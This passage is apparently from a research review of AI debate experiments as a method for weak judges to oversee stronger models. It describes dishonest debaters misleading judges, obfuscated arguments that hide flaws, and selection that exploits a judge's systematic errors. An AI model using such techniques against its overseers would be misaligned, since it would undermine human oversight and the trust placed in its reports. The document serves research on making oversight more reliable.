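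All this explains why the correct side has an advantage, but for more persuasive debaters to help judges find the truth, that advantage also has to grow with persuasiveness. The evidence for this is less direct. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. For every model, best-of-N selection and critiques increased the average number of verified quotations. If the correct side has more good passages to draw on, using more verified quotations should help it more than the incorrect side.

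However, the quotation counts combine both sides, so we can't tell from them which side's evidence improved more. A debater with the incorrect answer can also find more genuine quotations and take them out of context, as in the debate about Paul in Tangier. The comparison of quotations and arguments used only best-of-16 debaters, so we can't tell from it whether the correct side's advantage would still grow if debaters had nothing to quote. Tests in mathematics and logic can examine this more directly.

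Consultancy is a bigger problem for this explanation. Consultants had the same quotation tool, and selection still helped the incorrect side more, so checkable evidence may be necessary for the 2024 result but cannot be sufficient. The result probably also depends on an opponent, who can show the judge passages a consultant would leave out.

### What an opponent adds

An opponent can introduce new evidence or reply to false claims. Replies are essential in the original proposal, because Irving and colleagues expected honest debaters to win by refuting lies. The 2024 experiments suggest that new evidence helped the correct side more than replies did.

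The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, or about 60. In 67% of these, the debater with the correct answer had used evidence poorly, and in 26% it had failed to respond adequately to its opponent. Often the debater never quoted a passage in the story that clearly settled the question, or it repeated a quotation instead of adding a new one. The categories overlap, since some of the unquoted passages would have disproved a claim by the opponent.

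These errors show that the correct side had a lot of room to improve, as the toy model requires. But the researchers examined only debates that the correct side lost, where we would expect it to have made mistakes. To compare the room for improvement on both sides, they would also have needed to count the opportunities that the incorrect side missed in debates it lost.

In about a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Better selection can help less in these cases, because the text may not contain a decisive passage.

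If replies were the main benefit, judges should do better when debaters have more chances to reply. Khan and colleagues tested this by extending debates between best-of-16 debaters to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high but did not improve, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. The language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

In a one-round debate, the judge reads two opposing cases and neither debater can reply to the other. This was enough to produce most or all of the benefit. The researchers chose three rounds because that was the minimum for debaters to criticise each other and then defend themselves, not because it produced the highest accuracy.

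The preference model's probability for drafts by the correct debater rose from round to round, while its probability for drafts by the incorrect debater fell. Rebuttal might explain this change, but the model's input includes the opponent's case only from the second round onwards. Having both cases in the input could change the scores even if neither debater refutes anything.

Khan and colleagues suspect that extra rounds also give the incorrect debater more chances to persuade, and that the correct debater chooses quotations too poorly to use its own extra rounds well. Replies might become more useful with debaters who choose evidence better. The tournament used three rounds throughout, so we can't tell from it whether the correct-side advantage would have grown without replies. Accuracy rose from 73% to 78% in Anthropic's early experiments with single-round debates, which hints that the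 advantage might have grown, although training the judge may explain part of that rise.

### Reluctance to argue for a falsehood

The correct side may also have an advantage because language models are bad at defending answers they believe to be wrong. Khan and colleagues attribute this problem to RLHF and saw it most clearly on datasets other than QuALITY, such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. There, a debater assigned the wrong answer often could not build a convincing case. It would concede, or point out the subtle errors it had introduced into its own solution to reach that answer. Changes to the prompt did not fix this. They chose QuALITY partly because long stories contain some quotations to support almost any plausible answer, which makes concessions rarer.

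Concessions cannot easily explain why judges are more accurate when debaters are more persuasive. Conceding raises judge accuracy but lowers the debater's rating, so on its own it would make accuracy fall as persuasiveness rises, the opposite of the 2024 trend.

Best-of-16 should also filter out most concessions, because a draft that concedes will score badly. This helps the incorrect side more, which may partly explain why incorrect consultants gained so much. Trained honesty could still produce the trend if the more capable models were also more honest, or if models' arguments for wrong answers were so half-hearted that selection could not improve them much.

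Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of reluctance in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions without a correct answer. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Four models answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped questions on which any model changed its answer after a rewording, which left 145.

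The four models then debated each other on both sides of every question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, as judge. Carro and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating for arguing in line with its beliefs and another for arguing against them. All four were more persuasive when they agreed with their assigned position. The prompts forbade the debaters from conceding, so open concessions probably don't fully explain this result.

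The advantage was not clearly larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. In debates where the models took turns, OpenAI's o3 was the strongest debater overall and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the weaker ones, but both had relatively small gaps between their two ratings. Four debaters are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that sincerity matters more as debaters improve.

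Carro and colleagues also asked GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, to compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat usually rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The judge in the debates therefore favoured positions whose arguments GPT-5-chat considered worse. The researchers suggest that models may argue more elaborately when they are insincere, as people sometimes do when they lie, but they doubt how far this comparison applies.

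The debate judge's beliefs are another possible explanation. In simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same position in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on a given question, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues concluded that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge often shared the debaters' moral views, a model arguing for its own belief would also tend to be arguing for the judge's. The published prompts may have added to this effect. Debaters had instructions to persuade a judge with a personality opposed to their beliefs, but the real judge had instructions to be objective, so debaters may have aimed some of their arguments at the wrong kind of judge.

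In the QuALITY experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of a debater's answer being correct from the effect of the debater believing it. GPT-4-Turbo answers 92.5% of the questions correctly when it can read the story, so a GPT-4-Turbo debater with the correct answer is nearly always defending what it believes. Questions that the debater gets wrong would be a cleaner test, because if the correct side kept its advantage on them, the debater's belief in its answer could not be the reason.

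### Better arguments or better models

A debater's rating depended mainly on its underlying language model, and better models are also better readers. A large part of the task is finding the right passage in a long story. Better reading may help the correct side more because the story has more passages that support the correct answer. In that case, persuasiveness and judge accuracy would rise together across models because both depend on general ability, even if making a given model more persuasive did not improve accuracy.

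Comparing versions of the same model avoids this problem, but those versions span a narrower range of ratings. For GPT-4-Turbo, adding up the gaps from three matches puts best-of-16 about 73 points above the plain version, while the strongest and weakest debaters are about 400 points apart. If judge accuracy rose steadily by 20 percentage points across that full range, a 73-point gain in rating would add fewer than four percentage points, too little to detect reliably with 400 questions.

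GPT-3.5-Turbo offers a better test because its best-of-16 version leads the plain one by 214 points, but the researchers left it out of the analysis that compared only best-of-N debaters. They report that judge accuracy rose more consistently with the number of drafts when GPT-4-Turbo both scored and judged the arguments than when GPT-4-Base scored them. This suggests some gain within a model, though it may depend on matching the judge's preferences.

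Comparing models with similar ratings would also help. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked just above GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4. Judges should be about equally accurate with either debater if persuasiveness matters most, but more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo if general ability matters more.

So far, the evidence for a trend across models is much stronger than the evidence for a trend within a single model. Debate may therefore keep improving as models improve, even if training a particular model to win debates does not make its judge more accurate.

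### Questions on which truth should lose

Even perfect debaters can leave a judge with the wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied when this happens in a mathematical model called feature debate. The world consists of a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Debaters take turns revealing one feature each. They can choose which feature to reveal but cannot lie about it, on the assumption that the opponent would expose a lie and the judge would punish it. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on the revealed features but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen them strategically.

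If each debater can reveal N features and the question depends on no more than N, truth wins. A debater with the correct answer can reveal everything relevant without help. But if the question depends on even one more feature, the judge can end up completely wrong in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **Unfair questions** require more evidence from one side. To prove that 20 conditions all hold, an honest debater has to reveal all 20, while a dishonest one only has to avoid revealing them.
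- **Unstable debates** leave the outcome uncertain until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of switches are on, the last unseen switch can always reverse the answer.
- **Distracting evidence** raises a serious but misleading problem that takes time to explain away. A dishonest debater can keep raising such problems until the debate ends.

Unfair questions resemble some of the questions that led to errors in the 2024 experiments, where the correct answer was implicit or hard to demonstrate with quotations. Making debaters more persuasive would not solve this problem, because a debater needs little skill to withhold evidence, and proving the correct answer takes more space than the debate allows.

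Debate works better when each piece of evidence is independent of the rest, given the answer. The judge can then add up the strength of the evidence on each side, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest pieces. For illustration, suppose that the correct side has four pieces worth 2 each, while the incorrect side has one worth 3 and one worth 1:

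| Rounds | Correct side's total | Incorrect side's total | Correct side's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In a one-round debate, greater skill makes the judge less accurate on this question. An unskilled debater defending the incorrect answer might pick a piece of evidence at random and lose half the time, while a skilled one would always pick the piece worth 3 and win. With three rounds, the correct side wins at either level of skill because the incorrect side runs out of evidence. So whether persuasion helps can depend on the length of the debate and how each side's evidence is distributed, even when the correct side has more evidence overall.

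Kovařík and Carey also suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the result, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. When Carro and colleagues had debaters take turns, the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote simultaneously, which removes this advantage but also means the check can't be applied to their debates.

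### Flaws that nobody can find

In feature debate, the honest debater knows where the relevant evidence is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a harder case, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. While testing debates between people about physics problems, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error.

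Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. A fast test can show that it has factors, but finding them is far beyond known methods. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each claim in two. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and if only one is false, checking one at random finds the error about 0.1% of the time.

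Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause real trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and is about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and that the claim supports its answer, then defends each of these points in the same way. An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, so the judge can't simply reject long arguments.

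Extra skill can help the dishonest debater without helping the honest one, because finding the flaw in a dishonest argument could require an impractical amount of computation. The hidden-text experiments barely test this possibility, because arguments are at most 150 words long and a debater who suspects a false claim can check it against a short story.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation short enough for an AI to follow may become far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. Debates on such questions can explore only part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible in a way it wouldn't be if debaters wrote out their complete arguments and the judge checked every step.

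In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover divides its answer into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability looks wrong and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until a person can check the result. The prover earns a reward only when it correctly identifies the direction of an error.

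So the estimator doesn't need to find the flaw. If one of 100 claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1% chance of being false. The prover cannot reliably point to a bad estimate, so it gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward small, using a limited multiple of the prover's computation.

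An honest prover can also win, but only if it can answer the smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its separate claims create only limited doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each claim has at most a probability ε of differing from what the prover says, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

Suppose that two thirds of all studies find a drug effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true is much less stable. Its ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each claim could make the argument certain to fail. The protocol rejects such an argument even if it is correct, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

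Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their main theorem because they had defined stability incorrectly in an earlier version. In the corrected version, from July 2026, the reward guaranteed to an honest prover shrinks with each level of division. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guarantee is only 1/4,096, and the estimator's errors must be even smaller to keep a dishonest prover from earning as much. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error and includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each division. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that divide into a few claims at a time.

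## Mathematics, logic and code: tests without a hidden text

In the hidden-text setting, the judge relies on the debaters because it cannot read the story, and a program checks their quotations. On questions in mathematics, logic and programming, the judge reads the same problem as the debaters, so it can work out an answer and ignore what they write. If they disagree about a step in a calculation, the judge has to check the step itself, because no quotation can settle the dispute. These questions are closer to the original purpose of debate, because the debaters' advantage over the judge has to come from better reasoning.

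A judge that can solve some problems alone also distorts the ratings. Suppose a judge ignores every transcript and still gets 80% of the questions right. Whichever debater has the correct answer then wins 80% of the time. The Elo formula gives every debater a 241-point advantage on the correct side, so the truth looks much easier to defend even though the arguments made no difference. Every pair of debaters also ties once both have argued each answer, so all the aggregate ratings are equal.

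Most judges are somewhere in between. If a judge ignores the debate on half of the questions, a debater that would otherwise win 76% of its debates wins only 63%, and its Elo lead shrinks from 200 points to about 92. Debate can change the judge's accuracy only on the other half. More persuasive debaters might still help there, but the effect would be harder to detect.

### Early failures

Khan and colleagues tried questions of this kind before they chose QuALITY. GPT-4 argued for two possible answers to questions from ten datasets, including MMLU, and also judged the debates. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate after a debate than GPT-4 was without one. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The comparison was strict because the score without debate came from the best of four ways of prompting a single model on each dataset.

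GPT-4 already answered more than 70% of these questions correctly without help, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers therefore tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They had the impression that the debaters knew too little about these questions to argue persuasively. When the judge and debaters are the same model, debate seems to need questions that are hard for the judge but not for the debaters, and such questions are difficult to find.

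Khan and colleagues also paired GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after reading the debates than alone. They suspected that Claude 2 was too weak at weighing arguments and suggested trying again with the next generation of models. None of these attempts tested whether more persuasive debaters would have helped more.

Another obstacle was the debaters' reluctance to defend wrong answers, a problem that was rare on QuALITY. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a New York University project in which people who could not program judged debates about code. The judges had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce for a given input. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

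### Nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hide a text from the judge, five "closed" tasks show everyone the same question, and one adds images that everyone can see.

| Task | Subject | Source of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Stories hidden from the judge | The best distractor, as in 2024 |
| BoolQ | Wikipedia articles hidden from the judge | The other of two possible answers |
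| GPQA-extractive | Hard science, with an expert's explanation hidden from the judge | A random wrong option |
| GPQA | Hard science | A random wrong option |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | A random wrong option |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | A random wrong option |
| PrOntoQA | Chains of logical deduction | The correct chain with statements negated |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | A program that computes a different result |
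| MMMU | College-level questions with images | A random wrong option |

In the main experiment, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated over three rounds with best-of-4 selection. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B). On tasks with a hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or with no help. This part of the 2024 result therefore held for new models and texts.

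On closed tasks, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over no help mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helps slightly or not at all when the judge can see everything.

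This may be partly because ordinary training prepares language models much better to answer questions directly than to judge debates. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding either lowered their accuracy or made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then follow their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

### Ratings and accuracy across tasks

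To test the link between persuasiveness and accuracy, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. They sampled 512 pairings, split equally among the datasets. The debates had only one round, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged them. Their version of the Elo formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so a lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 61% instead of 64%.

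On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer grew slightly. On closed tasks, which have no hidden text, ratings and judge accuracy varied much less between debaters, and the advantage showed no clear trend. Every debater had an advantage when arguing for the correct answer, and the correct answer was especially easy to defend on closed tasks.

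We would expect this pattern if the judge often decides for itself. Its own knowledge gives any debater arguing for the correct answer an advantage, and the debaters' skill changes few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that skill matters more when there is a hidden text, because the judge then relies more on what the debaters tell it. A large advantage for the correct side on a closed task is therefore poor evidence that debate works.

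The sample is also small. Five debaters form ten pairs, so each pair met about 51 times on average. This gives a pair's win rate a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about four in the 2024 tournament, and the margin is wider for individual tasks. The lack of a clear trend on closed tasks therefore doesn't rule out a modest one. Kenton and colleagues describe their results overall as weakly promising for debate, but say that the stronger 2024 trend may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

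Best-of-4 selection seemed to raise Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. In the main experiment, too, judges did about as well when the debaters wrote only one draft. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for training on debates, since best-of-N is supposed to approximate it. But their selection differed from that of Khan and colleagues in several ways:

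- The debater model chose the most persuasive draft, whereas in 2024 the model that chose was usually the same as the judge. This can't explain the result in the rating experiment, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was both debater and judge there.
- The model compared the four drafts with one another. In 2024, the preference model gave each draft a separate score against a dummy opponent. Direct comparison avoids the dummy's distortions, but a single choice among four drafts may pick up small differences less reliably than a probability does.
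- Four drafts apply much less pressure than 16, about 0.6 nats per argument instead of 1.8.
- Outside QuALITY, many of the wrong answers were random instead of especially tempting. If a wrong answer is easy to reject, a better argument against it adds little.

The small number of questions may matter as much as any of these. In the 2024 tournament, best-of-4 raised Claude 2.1's rating by 79 points. If judge accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over the full range of ratings, that gain would add only about four percentage points. With 128 questions per task, the margin of error on a single task is about plus or minus eight percentage points. Kenton and colleagues could therefore have missed an effect as large as the one on QuALITY.

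### When the judge misses a correct objection

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates on closed tasks in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve were from the logic task PrOntoQA. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical error, and only one loss was due to poor debating by the honest debater. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not act on it.

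The errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six of the 12, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued poorly, and in two others the judge was inattentive and focused on only part of the question. One was due to a logical error, and in the last, settling the question would have required outside information.

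On QuALITY, by contrast, most of the human judges' errors in debate involved poor use of evidence by the debater with the correct answer. A more skilled debater can fix that by finding a better quotation, but can do much less for a judge that has read a correct objection and failed to follow it. Here, the judge seems to be the limiting factor, which would explain why better debaters helped little. However, the two samples come from different kinds of judges, and 24 debates are too few to say how common each error is.

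### Letting the model choose its answer

In all these tests, the researchers assigned the answers. Kenton and colleagues also studied "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes, and introduced "open debate", in which one debater (the protagonist) argues for the answer it believes and its opponent must argue for the other. For both, they asked the model each question directly and reused the existing transcripts in which its assigned answer matched its own. The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images.

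In open consultancy, the judge usually believed the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Even so, overall accuracy on tasks with a hidden text was lower in open debate than in open consultancy. On the other tasks, it was about equal for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones.

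This is because correct choices are much more common than wrong ones. If 84% of choices are correct, each percentage point of accuracy the judge loses on them cancels out a gain of more than five points on the wrong ones. At 88%, it cancels out more than seven.

For training, however, the difference in approval between correct and wrong choices matters more than overall accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 95% of correct choices and 80% of wrong ones in open consultancy, and 85% and 45% in open debate. If 84% of choices are correct, debate lowers overall accuracy from 83% to 80% but widens the difference in approval from 15 points to 40. Debate would therefore give a model a much stronger incentive to choose correctly, even though the judge is wrong slightly more often.

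This is an argument for debate on closed tasks, and the objection that consultants are unfairly assigned wrong answers does not apply to it. However, Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model's wrong choices come from harder questions, so the difference in approval would partly reflect how hard the questions were. The comparison also used the same debater throughout, so it shows the value of an opponent but not whether the opponent should be more persuasive.

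### A second test on school mathematics

Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, tested the link again on one closed task. They took 100 questions from GSM8K and generated a wrong answer with a false proof for each. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta debated each other in a round robin, with one round per debate. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two of Meta's small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

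The results were much like those of Kenton and colleagues. Debate only slightly outperformed consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge answering without help. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate.

The ratings look odd, though. Both Llama judges ranked GPT-4o last of the seven debaters, and even GPT-4o as a judge ranked itself fifth and the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo first. The judges also tended to favour related models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated itself highest, and Llama 2 7B rated the larger Llama 2 13B highest.

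If ratings depend this much on how closely the models are related, they are a poor measure of how well a debater explains mathematics, and a link with accuracy would be surprising. GPT-4o's low rank may also mean that it defended false proofs badly, which would lower its rating while making its debates easier to judge. This experiment gives another reason to doubt that high ratings make judges more accurate on closed tasks, but it provides little evidence about the effect of better explanations.

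### Selecting better speeches about code and puzzles

These experiments mostly compared different models. Elasky and Nakasako isolated the effect of persuasion much better by keeping the models and their solutions fixed and varying only the speeches. For each speech, they compared a single draft with the highest-scoring of four drafts. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B.

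The problems came from BigCodeBench+, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. In one format, two debaters each defended their own solution. In the other, a proposer defended one solution against a critic. The debaters weren't assigned solutions, so both could be right or both wrong, and the judge could decide accordingly. In a two-option debate, the judge knows that exactly one side is right and only has to compare them.

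Debate made the judge more likely to endorse wrong solutions. In the format with two GPT-5-mini solutions to a programming task, the judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions without speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, it gave the right verdict 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters answering each other's objections convince the judge that one of them must be right.

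Across 16 combinations of task, model, format and number of drafts, the judge was less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. It did at least as well in nearly every condition when shown only the solutions, without the speeches. On these tasks, the strong model's solutions helped the judge, but its arguments generally did not.

Selecting better speeches had more encouraging results on the puzzles. In the format with a proposer and a critic, best-of-4 selection raised the GPT-5 judge's accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only condition in which debate overtook consultancy. Debate improved mostly because the judge's rate of endorsing wrong solutions fell by 14.7 percentage points.

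The table shows how much more debate gained from best-of-4 than consultancy did in this format. All four differences are statistically significant.

| Models | Puzzles (ARC-AGI) | Programming (BigCodeBench+) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +10.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Qwen3 | +8.8 points | −2.3 points |

On the puzzles, selection helped the judge in debate but not in consultancy, the same direction as in 2024. This is the best evidence so far that the contrast can appear without a hidden text or checked quotations. On the programming tasks, selection helped slightly more in consultancy than in debate. In the format with two solutions, none of the four differences was significant.

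One explanation is that the programming tasks were too easy. Both GPT-5 debaters solved the problem in 82% of rounds, compared with 44% on the puzzles, so there were few wrong solutions to expose. Elasky and Nakasako therefore give more weight to the puzzles. They also think arguments vary more in quality in debate than in consultancy, so selection can make more difference in debate.

In the original BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing them raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Many of the judge's apparent errors had been errors in the answer key. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports dropping BigCodeBench from later experiments because of poor labels, and ARC-AGI because newer models solved nearly all of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*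 reports that debate did help in some later tests on code and logic, when the critic could classify answers better than the judge.

### Selecting solutions and critiques separately

When both debaters improve together, it is hard to know which improvement matters. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment varied the two sides separately. They used best-of-N as a low-compute stand-in for debate training and measured how often the selected solution was correct, rather than how often the judge was right. They point out that an unreliable judge can still improve a model if its scores favour correct solutions on average.

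They tested 28 questions, drawn from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI and miniF2F, where the task is to prove theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. The debater, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved each question in at most 60% of attempts. The method works as follows:

1. The debater writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution. In a longer version, it also writes 20 rebuttals of each critique.
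2. A weaker judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, reads each solution with a critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For a given strength of critic, such as best-of-10, the researchers calculate the score that each solution would get on average if the critic chose the most damaging of 10 critiques.
4. They then apply best-of-N to the solutions, using these scores, and check whether the selected solution is correct.

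The full version takes about 52,500 calls to the debater and costs roughly $500 per question. It scores each solution against real critiques instead of the dummy opponent that Khan and colleagues used for selection, so a solution that can't withstand criticism gets a low score.

With no critic, stronger selection on LiveCodeBench raised the share of solutions that the judge accepted but lowered the share that were correct. On ARC-AGI, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When an ordinary critic was added, with no selection among its critiques, the judge accepted fewer solutions on both LiveCodeBench and Lean, and more of the selected solutions were correct.

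Making the critic more persuasive through best-of-10 selection barely changed accuracy on any of the three kinds of question. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but lowered it on Lean, and selecting among the rebuttals also made little difference. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 more questions picked at random from those Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved.

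This invented example shows how a critic can help a judge even when improving the critic further would not. Each number is the judge's estimated probability that a solution is correct.

| Solution | No critique | Typical critique | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Without a critique, the wrong solution ranks first and is selected. A typical critique is enough to put the right solution ahead, and the most damaging critique widens that lead but doesn't change the choice. A stronger critic would matter only on questions where the wrong solution stays ahead after a typical critique. Arcadia Alignment suggests that harder questions, or much stronger selection of solutions, might produce more such cases.

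Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI when the researchers let the debater's thinking run as long as the longest debate transcript before it wrote its solution, so the extra text does not fully explain the benefit on those two benchmarks. On Lean, the extra thinking helped more than the debate.

Selecting critiques helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, mainly because stronger critics worked out a specific input on which the program failed. On another question, even the best-of-10 critic could not find such an input, and selection made the results worse.

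One of the published examples is less reassuring than it looks. The program has to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, but it uses a wrong formula. The simplest case that exposes the error is a walk that starts at a centre with two neighbours. A weak critique gave 6 steps for this case, which agrees with the formula, and left the judge's estimate at 0.59. The estimate fell to zero with a strong critique that gave 4 as the correct answer and rejected the formula.

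The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first neighbour and one step back. From the centre, it moves to the other neighbour half the time, and otherwise spends two steps revisiting the first neighbour and returning before it tries again. Reaching the other neighbour from the centre therefore takes three steps on average. The strong critique reached the right verdict through wrong arithmetic, and the judge accepted it completely. A debater could presumably use an equally confident miscalculation against a correct program, with no verified quotation to expose the error.

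The finding about stronger critics is still uncertain because the estimates become noisier as selection narrows to the few most damaging critiques. Arcadia Alignment says it cannot tell from the results whether improving the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking out the most damaging critique added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. More criticism may therefore help mainly by making the judge's score less random.

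The researchers turned off Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning to save money, which may also have weakened the critics. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which could make the judge suspicious. The method also selects solutions and critiques separately for each question, so it cannot show whether a debater would learn a trick that fools the judge on many questions. Testing that requires training, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues have since tried on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

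## What the judge must be able to do

How persuasive a debater is depends on the judge. If the judge has a weakness, selecting for winning arguments also selects for arguments that exploit it, so debaters' ratings can rise without the debates becoming more informative. Whether more persuasive debaters help therefore depends partly on what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

### What selection rewards when the judge errs

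Random mistakes do fairly little harm. A judge that sometimes misreads a transcript brings every debater's win rate closer to 50%, which bunches the ratings together but doesn't favor any style of argument. Fewer random mistakes may be one reason the strongest judge in Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo, spread the debaters over the widest range of ratings. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because selecting arguments for persuasiveness can favor the ones that cause those mistakes.

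A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that drafts vary in the quality of their evidence and in how much they have of some style the judge likes. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. The judge's score for a draft is its evidence plus b times its style. Best-of-16 picks the highest score, which improves both:

gain in evidence = 1.77 / √(1 + b²)

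gain in style = 1.77 × b / √(1 + b²)

| Weight on style (b) | Gain in evidence (standard deviations) | Gain in style (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 |

When a debater argues against a copy of itself, both sides improve in style and the gains roughly cancel, but the evidence improves less than it could have. Style misleads the judge only if it helps the wrong answer more, which is plausible when that side has little good evidence to find. A consultant has no opponent, so nothing cancels its gain in style.

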